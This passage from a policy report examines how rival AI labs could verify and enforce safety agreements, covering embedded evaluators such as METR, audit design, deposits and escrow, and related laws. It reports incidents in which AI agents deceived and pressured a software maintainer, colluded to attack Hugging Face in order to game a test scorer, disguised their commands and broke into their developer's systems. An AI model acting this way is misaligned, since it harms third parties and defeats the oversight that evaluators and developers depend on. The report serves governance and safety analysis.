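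These institutes can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons, which a private evaluator usually can't. But a foreign lab, or one on bad terms with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon in 2026, may not want officials to hold its secrets. Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic has said that during a test by the British institute, its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. A contract with an evaluator should settle who pays if a test causes damage.

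Cross-testing and government testing examine the model, but checking a limit on pace requires someone inside the lab to see what the lab does. For example, it may be using an unreleased model to build the next one.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR the embedded access that Amodei had promised in September. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. It can still require METR to redact certain kinds of sensitive information.

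METR was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of this work came before the October announcement, so it only partly tests the new arrangement.

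METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Their main evidence was a score combining many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as "around twice as quickly".

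That range is too wide to settle a dispute about pace. Suppose the labs had agreed that capabilities could grow at most 1.5 times as fast as before. Anthropic would be in breach by METR's central estimate, but it could reply that METR also considered 1.3 plausible. METR could not remove this uncertainty in eleven weeks inside the company, because much of it comes from the tests. An agreement should therefore rely on duties that an evaluator can check more precisely, such as a waiting period.

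Outsiders have even less evidence. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its broad conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing. The missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

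Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that rivals could use the redacted details, which he regarded as business secrets, to speed up their own research. This is plausible, since a rival would want estimates of algorithmic progress. But the same argument would apply to almost any good evidence about the pace of progress, so labs will withhold more of the stronger evidence.

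Brinsa gives an example of what the public can miss. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup had plausibly passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement sounded more certain than Anthropic was, though it was not false.

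The factor of two matters because labs use such figures as triggers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under a shared agreement, someone would have to decide whether the lab or the evaluator was right.

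METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, but if rival labs promised each other to devote a minimum share of compute to safety, they would need this check, and their agreement should not let a lab cancel it.

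### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's other main case of 2026 began with an accident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

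These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data turned out to be inadequate. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts.

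OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, similar incidents during training, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, although METR considers that necessary for a thorough investigation. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. These limits prevented the investigators from establishing whether the behaviour was part of a longer pattern, but they don't cast doubt on the findings about that week.

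Like Anthropic, OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from passages marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The two companies may differ in openness, but the evaluations also covered different subjects. An account of how agents went wrong helps a rival much less than an account of how to speed up research. Labs should therefore find it easier to share an evaluator that studies accidents than one that studies the pace of research.

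The investigation also exposed a weakness in any check that depends on records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team examined, an agent had successfully disguised some of the commands it was running. The cases were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. But an evaluator who reads a lab's logs needs to know that nobody has falsified them, so evaluators should have a copy of the raw activity from a system the agents cannot reach.

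Altman had said in September that OpenAI would embed evaluators too. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes one further visit to OpenAI. In that visit, described on 22 October, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. The list runs to 5 November and shows no continuing presence at OpenAI and no visits to Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. OpenAI has given outsiders more access than those three companies have, but only for a few days or weeks at a time and on particular questions.

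| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the lab controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic cross-test, 2025 | Each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Everything about its own training and internal use |
| US and UK institutes, 2024–25 | Models before release | Whether to take part |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Over a thousand transcripts from one incident | The dates and questions; redaction of anything not public |
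| METR's research assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal test scores, training metrics and interviews | Individual requests; redaction of anything not public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Redaction of certain sensitive information |

### The case against METR

METR has criticised labs in public, but a rival lab would want to know whether METR can do so without endangering its own position. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published four days after Amodei's September essay, Gyges (2026) argued that it cannot. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, a comparison Gyges considers badly misleading.

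METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Money is another concern. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which the labs sell. It grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

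Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

METR's own publications are the best answer to the charge of bias. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim only because of other evidence that had appeared since. In November it disclosed the redactions, the cancelled check on compute and a conflict of its own. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

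METR would not have published these things if it only wanted to please Anthropic. But none of them forced Anthropic to delay a model, so they don't show what METR would do if a negative finding could cost the company billions. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Money from other sources makes METR less dependent on the labs. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would let it hire many more people. Its free use of the labs' models is a more serious concern. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth at public prices. METR could not resell that access, but it could not have afforded many such investigations without it. METR's ties to Anthropic matter more in an agreement between labs than for the public, because OpenAI or SpaceXAI might reasonably fear that METR would interpret ambiguous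 evidence more kindly at Anthropic than elsewhere, even if it was trying hard to be fair.

Anthropic's other choice has the opposite strengths. On 18 September it named Accenture, a very large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is to attack the newest models in search of weaknesses, assess their behaviour and test safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture can easily supply enough people, but Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

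Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, including that the evaluator publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet that requirement. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in an AI developer from evaluating that developer's systems, discloses whether each evaluation was paid for, and publishes the share of its income that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent of Transluce's revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent.

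The disclosure lets OpenAI see the imbalance but does not correct it. AEF-1 also covers how evaluators behave, but according to Stanciuc, the biggest gap at the time of the Accenture deal was that there was no standard for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report.

### Evidence that others can check

Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that an auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. Financial auditors have both, but the labs' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She wants evaluators to concentrate on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can.

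Open evidence would let labs learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy the useful ones. Labs find it socially and legally hard to share such details in private, she writes, so they learn them mostly from what others publish. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from speed, could also join the argument about standards. Open evidence would also let others judge the evaluator, because if METR publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether its investigation was careful, lazy or too friendly to the lab.

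Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that some evidence about risk also shows how to develop AI faster. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out to protect intellectual property. She and Anthropic disagree over how much, and the November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of what she had asked for.

Cotra's objection applies less to the simpler duties in an agreement between labs. Even without a science of AI risk, an evaluator could now audit whether a lab kept a new model away from its capability researchers for 14 days, or reported an incident within the time allowed. To audit a promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, the evaluator would have to make the scientific judgement that Cotra says nobody can yet make reliably. Labs that adopt such a duty anyway are agreeing to accept a particular panel's opinion, and their contract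 should state this.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

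They began with 473 plants and randomly selected about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, which is called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

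The old system had worked very badly. For one common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the legal limit, when 59 percent actually did. At least 56 percent of the plants that passed were breaking the law, so a pass gave the regulator almost no information.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Many of the same audit firms worked under both systems, so the improvement came from the rules and did not require more honest auditors.

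Anthropic's arrangements resemble the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture and pays Accenture directly, and nobody repeats their work. METR takes no fee, so it avoids one of the pressures the Indian auditors faced, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

Five labs can pool their payments just as 500 factories can, but random assignment is harder because few organisations have the skill to evaluate a frontier lab and some of them have ties to one. Back-checking requires a second evaluator who can see the same unredacted evidence. It also works best on something two people can measure in the same way, and a judgement about how fast research is accelerating is much less exact than a chimney reading. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so their results don't show which one the labs could safely leave out. The plants also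 knew that the regulator could close them, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

### Examiners with legal powers

Bank examiners have the powers that Gyges finds outside evaluators of AI labs lack. At the largest American banks, examiners from federal agencies work on site all year. They can demand any record and question staff under oath. Obstructing them is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. If they find serious problems, their agency can order the bank to change its conduct, fine it, remove its executives or, as a last resort, close it.

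Banks pay for much of this supervision, but they can't use the money to pressure their examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets the fees it charges them, and a bank that dislikes its examiner can't hire another. Senior examiners also have to wait a year after leaving before working for a bank they examined. The METR employee who received an offer from Anthropic faced no such rule.

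Even with these powers, an evaluator may fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had been too slow to make the bank fix them. An evaluator at an AI lab could likewise spend months recording a danger while waiting for more evidence. Contracts can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the lab to fix each problem and requiring the evaluator to tell the other signers if the lab misses it.

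A private contract can give evaluators a right to records and interviews, which a court or an arbitrator could enforce, but it can't make obstruction a crime or give anyone the power to close a lab. Evaluators with such a contract would be in a weaker position than bank examiners but a much stronger one than METR, whose access depends on its host's continued goodwill.

### Terms for a shared evaluator

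No lab should choose its own evaluator. The signers could draw up a list of qualified organisations, let each lab strike out one it believes is biased against it or towards a rival, and assign the rest by lot for two-year terms. With five labs and only six or seven plausible candidates, the vetoes might leave one or two. Teams drawn from several organisations would help, because a lab could then object to particular people instead of a whole organisation. Only the other signers should be able to dismiss a lab's evaluator before the term ends.

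The labs should pay into a common fund before the work starts, in proportion to their computing power or revenue. The fund should buy whatever model use the evaluators need, so that a lab can't punish a critical report by withholding money or tokens. Part of the fund should pay for back-checks, in which a second team re-examines a random sample of an evaluator's findings. If the sample is one in five, an evaluator who has covered up five breaches has a 67 percent chance of having at least one of them re-examined.

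Rivals need to know whether a lab is complying, but not how its models work. The evaluator's contract can specify different amounts of information for different readers.

| Reader | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The lab under evaluation | A draft, with a few days to request redactions on grounds listed in the contract |
| The other signers | A finding on each duty, how sure the evaluator is, and immediate notice of a suspected breach |
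| A second evaluator, bound to secrecy | All the evidence, including everything redacted |
| The public | The findings, the scope of the work and a description of what is missing |

Redactions should be limited to narrow, listed categories, such as details that would help someone attack a system or copy a training method. "Anything not public" is too broad a category because it covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. If the lab and the evaluator disagree about a passage, the second evaluator can decide whether it falls into one of the listed categories and whether the published conclusion still follows without it. METR did something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic showed it both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

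Several labs have also agreed to take part in an industry-wide report without the right to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from these companies' internal use of AI. A shared evaluator could issue such a report every few months. Covering all the signers in one document would make it easy to notice a lab that had refused a request the others agreed to.

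Labs will sometimes refuse an evaluator's request, and some will have innocent reasons. A lab may be dealing with a security emergency, or the evaluator may have asked for something unrelated to the agreement. The contract could give the lab 48 hours to produce the material or offer another way of establishing the same fact. After that, the evaluator would tell the other signers what it had asked for and that the lab had refused. The refusal should count as a breach in itself, even if nobody can prove that the lab was hiding something. Otherwise a lab with something to hide would always do better to refuse than to let the evaluator find it. The United States treated Russia's refusal of inspections as a breach in 2023.

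## Deposits, escrow and penalties for breaking the agreement

If an evaluator finds that a lab has broken the agreement, the lab can apologise and carry on unless it faces a penalty. No regulator is responsible for punishing a lab that breaks a private promise to its rivals, so the labs would have to put something valuable at risk when they sign.

### Why a lab might want to be punishable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why anyone would agree to be penalized for breaking a promise. Other people have little reason to rely on a promise that can be broken without penalty, so someone who exposes himself to punishment can make deals that he otherwise couldn't. Schelling pointed out that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without it, few people would lend them money or sign contracts with them.

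Economist Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (1983) examines how businesses can make their promises believable. Suppose a manufacturer needs a machine that is useful only for one customer's orders. If the customer might cancel, the manufacturer may refuse to buy the machine. The customer can reassure it by handing over a "hostage", something valuable that the customer loses if it cancels. A lab that slows down is in the manufacturer's position, because it can't recover the lost months if its rival didn't slow down too.

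A deposit that a lab forfeits if it cheats makes cheating less attractive and can compensate the lab that kept its word. Offering a deposit may also suggest that a lab intends to comply, since a lab that planned to cheat would expect to lose it and so be less willing to offer it.

Williamson saw that the holder of a hostage might be tempted to keep it. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally must send one to a rival's court, and he should send the one his rival would be less eager to keep. Cash and trade secrets are poor hostages by this test, because a rival lab would want either. If forfeited money went to the accuser, labs would have a reason to make weak accusations. The agreement could instead use the money to repay the other labs only for costs they can prove, and send the rest to a fund for safety research.

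### How large a deposit must be

Suppose a lab would gain $2 billion by secretly breaking the agreement in a given year, and inspectors would catch it 40 percent of the time. As with any penalty, the expected loss must at least equal the gain. If D is the deposit,

0.4 × D ≥ $2 billion, so D ≥ $5 billion

If inspectors also have a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest lab, that lab expects to lose 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million a year. Better evidence lowers both dollar amounts.

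| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of falsely accusing an honest lab | Deposit needed | Honest lab's expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 percent | $10 billion | $200 million |
| 40 percent | 2 percent | $5 billion | $100 million |
| 80 percent | 2 percent | $2.5 billion | $50 million |
| 80 percent | 0.5 percent | $2.5 billion | $12.5 million |

The deposit should be slightly larger, because an honest lab might lose it too. It deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes a lab more likely to lose it. In the main example, cheating raises that probability by 0.38, so the deposit must be $2 billion divided by 0.38, or about $5.3 billion. If inspectors accused honest labs as often as cheats, no deposit would deter cheating.

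An appeal is a cheap way to improve the evidence. Suppose a second team reviews each accusation and confirms 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. A cheat's chance of losing the deposit falls from 40 to 36 percent, so by the simpler formula the deposit must rise to about $5.6 billion. But an honest lab's chance of losing it falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, which cuts the lab's expected loss from $100 million to about $11 million.

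Locking up the money may cost more than the false accusations. If a lab deposits $5 billion at 4 percent interest when it could earn 10 percent by investing the money in its business, it gives up $300 million a year. It could avoid much of this cost with a standby letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay when it receives a specified document, such as a signed finding of breach. The lab would pay the bank a fee and keep using its money, though the bank might ask for collateral.

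None of this helps much if the gain from cheating is enormous. A $100 billion gain would require a $250 billion deposit at the same odds. Deposits therefore suit promises where the gain from cheating is modest, such as reporting incidents or observing a short waiting period.

### What a lab could put at stake

No lab has yet used a deposit, shares held in trust, sealed documents, agreed damages, insurance conditions or a charter term to back a safety agreement with a rival. All six are familiar in other kinds of business.

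A bank or law firm could hold a cash deposit in escrow, keeping the money until an agreed event occurs. An arbitration panel chosen in advance should judge whether a lab broke the agreement, so that the escrow agent only has to pay out when it receives the panel's decision. A deposit can fail if a lab decides that breaking the agreement is worth losing the money. If one breach forfeits the whole deposit, the lab also has no more money at stake if it continues. The panel should therefore be able to take a small share of the deposit for a late report and more for each week that a serious breach goes on.

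A trustee could hold shares in the lab instead. If the lab is worth $500 billion, 1 percent of its shares would match the $5 billion cash deposit, but the shares would become more valuable if cheating made the lab more valuable. A small stake still wouldn't deter cheating if the gain were very large. If a breach added $100 billion to the lab's value and inspectors caught 40 percent of breaches, the trustee would need to hold 42 percent of the shares.

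Losing votes might worry some leaders more than losing money. Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta through shares with extra votes. If the panel found a breach, a trustee could cast the leader's pledged votes until the lab fixed it, and then return them. A mistaken finding would then do less harm than if the leader lost the votes permanently. The lab could weaken the trustee by issuing new shares or moving its best researchers to another company, so the agreement would have to forbid both.

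Executives who decide to break the agreement should also have something to lose. They could place some of their own shares in the trust, so that ordinary shareholders would not bear the whole loss. OpenAI once used a similar threat for a much worse purpose. Until May 2024, its exit documents let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms after they became public.

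Software companies sometimes leave their source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to a customer if the company goes bankrupt. Labs could similarly deposit sealed training records or the unredacted version of an evaluator's report. The event that triggers their release should be simple enough for the agent to recognise without a hearing, such as a lab missing a reporting deadline by 30 days. The panel would have to decide more debatable cases.

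A lab might deposit incomplete documents, so an evaluator should inspect them before sealing them and keep a hash to reveal later changes. A sealed training method may also be out of date within months. Documents should go only to the panel or a regulator, never to other labs, because a disclosure made after a false alarm can't be reversed the way a payment can. No lab should use model weights as collateral, since releasing a dangerous model would cause the harm that the agreement exists to prevent.

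An insurer could make a lab's liability cover depend on keeping the agreement. The insurer would decide whether the lab had complied, and a court could review its decision. But an insurer may not look closely until somebody makes a claim, which could be long after the breach. It also cares about the losses it would have to pay for, and a lab that trains too fast may cause none for years. A company as rich as Google could do without cover. A mutual insurer owned by the labs, like those that nuclear plant operators own, would have more reason to watch its members.

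A lab could also write its duties into its corporate charter, the legal document that governs the company. Directors usually cannot change a charter without a shareholder vote, and the lab could give an outside trustee a special share with a veto over changes. The directors would initially decide whether the lab was complying. A rival probably could not sue under the charter if they were wrong, so the trustee would need the right to sue.

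Anthropic and OpenAI already have governance safeguards, but neither company's safeguards protect a promise to a rival. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, lets trustees with no financial stake elect a growing share of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change that arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 on terms it negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those terms included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. Formal powers can still be unenforceable in practice, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

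### Why a court may refuse to enforce a penalty

Instead of using these devices, labs could sue each other for damages. The injured lab would have to prove how much it had lost because, say, a rival trained a model two months early. That loss would be very hard to estimate, and the lab could not recover damages for the danger to everyone else. A lawsuit may also take too long. Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, lasted more than two years.

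Contracts often state in advance how much a party must pay for breaking them, which avoids later arguments about the size of the loss. This sum is known as liquidated damages. American courts generally enforce it if it is reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss, especially when the loss is hard to prove. They refuse if it is so large that it amounts to a penalty. The usual reason is that contract law exists to compensate people for broken promises, and leaves punishment to the state. Courts may apply the same test to a deposit that one side has already paid.

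The $5 billion deposit is vulnerable to this objection because its size is based on the cheating lab's gain and chance of escaping detection, rather than the other labs' losses. If a breach would probably cause the other labs to lose $1 billion, the cheating lab's lawyers would argue that the remaining $4 billion was a penalty, and the calculation in the previous example would be strong evidence for them.

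English law is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the company managing it had lost nothing directly. The company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available, and the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. Labs could argue that they have a legitimate interest in each other's restraint that goes well beyond lost sales. They could choose English law for their contract, but an American court might still refuse to enforce a term it considered contrary to public policy.

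Arbitration would help, because courts rarely re-examine an arbitrator's reasoning. The labs should also record how they estimated their losses and make the sum grow with the length and seriousness of the breach. They could also turn the penalty into a reward. Every lab would pay into a fund at the start and get part of its money back each quarter if the evaluator confirmed that it had complied. A court might still treat this as a penalty, so labs should not assume that it would enforce the full $5 billion.

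If the agreement limits the pace of AI development, an order to stop training may be more useful than a financial penalty. The agreement could let the panel issue such an order within days and ask a court to enforce it. Courts have discretion over these orders, so even a clearly worded clause does not guarantee one.

### Laws that punish broken promises

Some enforcers can act without the labs' permission. In most places, the government can sue a company that makes misleading claims about its products, and several newer laws deal specifically with frontier labs.

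| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Highest fine | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law | In force | $2,500 per violation | Attorney general and some local prosecutors |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |
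| Illinois's SB 315 | First duties begin on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The most important case so far concerns OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments while breaking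 its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators full details.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, an order to change its practices could matter far more to OpenAI than the fines.

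Under laws against deception, a lab that makes detailed safety promises gives prosecutors more to use against it than a lab that promises nothing. California's SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring promises. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

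But a lab can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If a breach had a 40 percent chance of being detected, a single $1 million fine would deter it only if it was worth less than $400,000 to the lab.

It can also be hard to say whether a lab has broken its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's threshold for high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had not added the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI disagreed but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project could not take the question to court under SB 53, because only the attorney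 general can.

SB 53's incident reporting rules have a similar gap. A lab must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of that term's definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, and done so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agreement between labs should define incidents much more broadly.

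New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to the privacy association IAPP. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that labs will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, but that the reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. A rival would therefore learn nothing from them unless the labs also agreed to send each other copies. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

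The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a lab is following its framework. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying by the industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the lab, and its fee may not depend on the result (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But the lab will still hire its own auditor, which was one of the main faults of Gujarat's old audit system.

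The European Union can impose much larger fines. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a fine of 3 percent would be about $10.5 billion. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Few labs would want to lose that market, so the threat could be very effective. It is less certain that the Commission can find breaches. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

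The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how labs can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission cannot fine a lab merely for breaking the code, but it can fine a lab for failing to meet the corresponding duty in the Act. Meta has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

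Labs could use these laws to strengthen a private agreement. If each signer copied its duties under the agreement into the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, breaking the agreement would also break California law, and the attorney general could act without new legislation. The agreement would have to forbid a lab from changing those passages without the others' consent. This approach would work best for duties that clearly concern catastrophic risk, such as testing a model before using it internally.

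The state laws may not last, though. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The accounting firm KPMG says it is unclear whether the government will challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws under an executive order on state AI rules. An agreement should keep its own penalties in case the state laws no longer apply.

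### Protecting employees who report a breach

Many of these penalties work only if someone outside the lab learns of the breach, and an employee may be the first to notice it. SB 53 forbids labs from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific, substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for example, the lab must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform their directors of reports every quarter. Directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

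These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a secret training run might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but breaking a private agreement is not necessarily illegal. Legislators removed SB 53's protections for contractors before passing the bill. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while Illinois will let covered employees use a state hotline. Yicai reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

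SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the lab, but it does not mention reports to a rival, a shared evaluator or an arbitration panel. The agreement would have to provide its own protection for anyone, including contractors, who reports a suspected breach to the evaluator or the panel. Each lab could promise not to sue them, dismiss them or cancel their shares, and the common fund could pay their legal costs. The agreement should give employees the right to enforce this promise themselves, because the other labs may not want to start a dispute over one person's job.

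## Sharing information and agreeing limits under competition law

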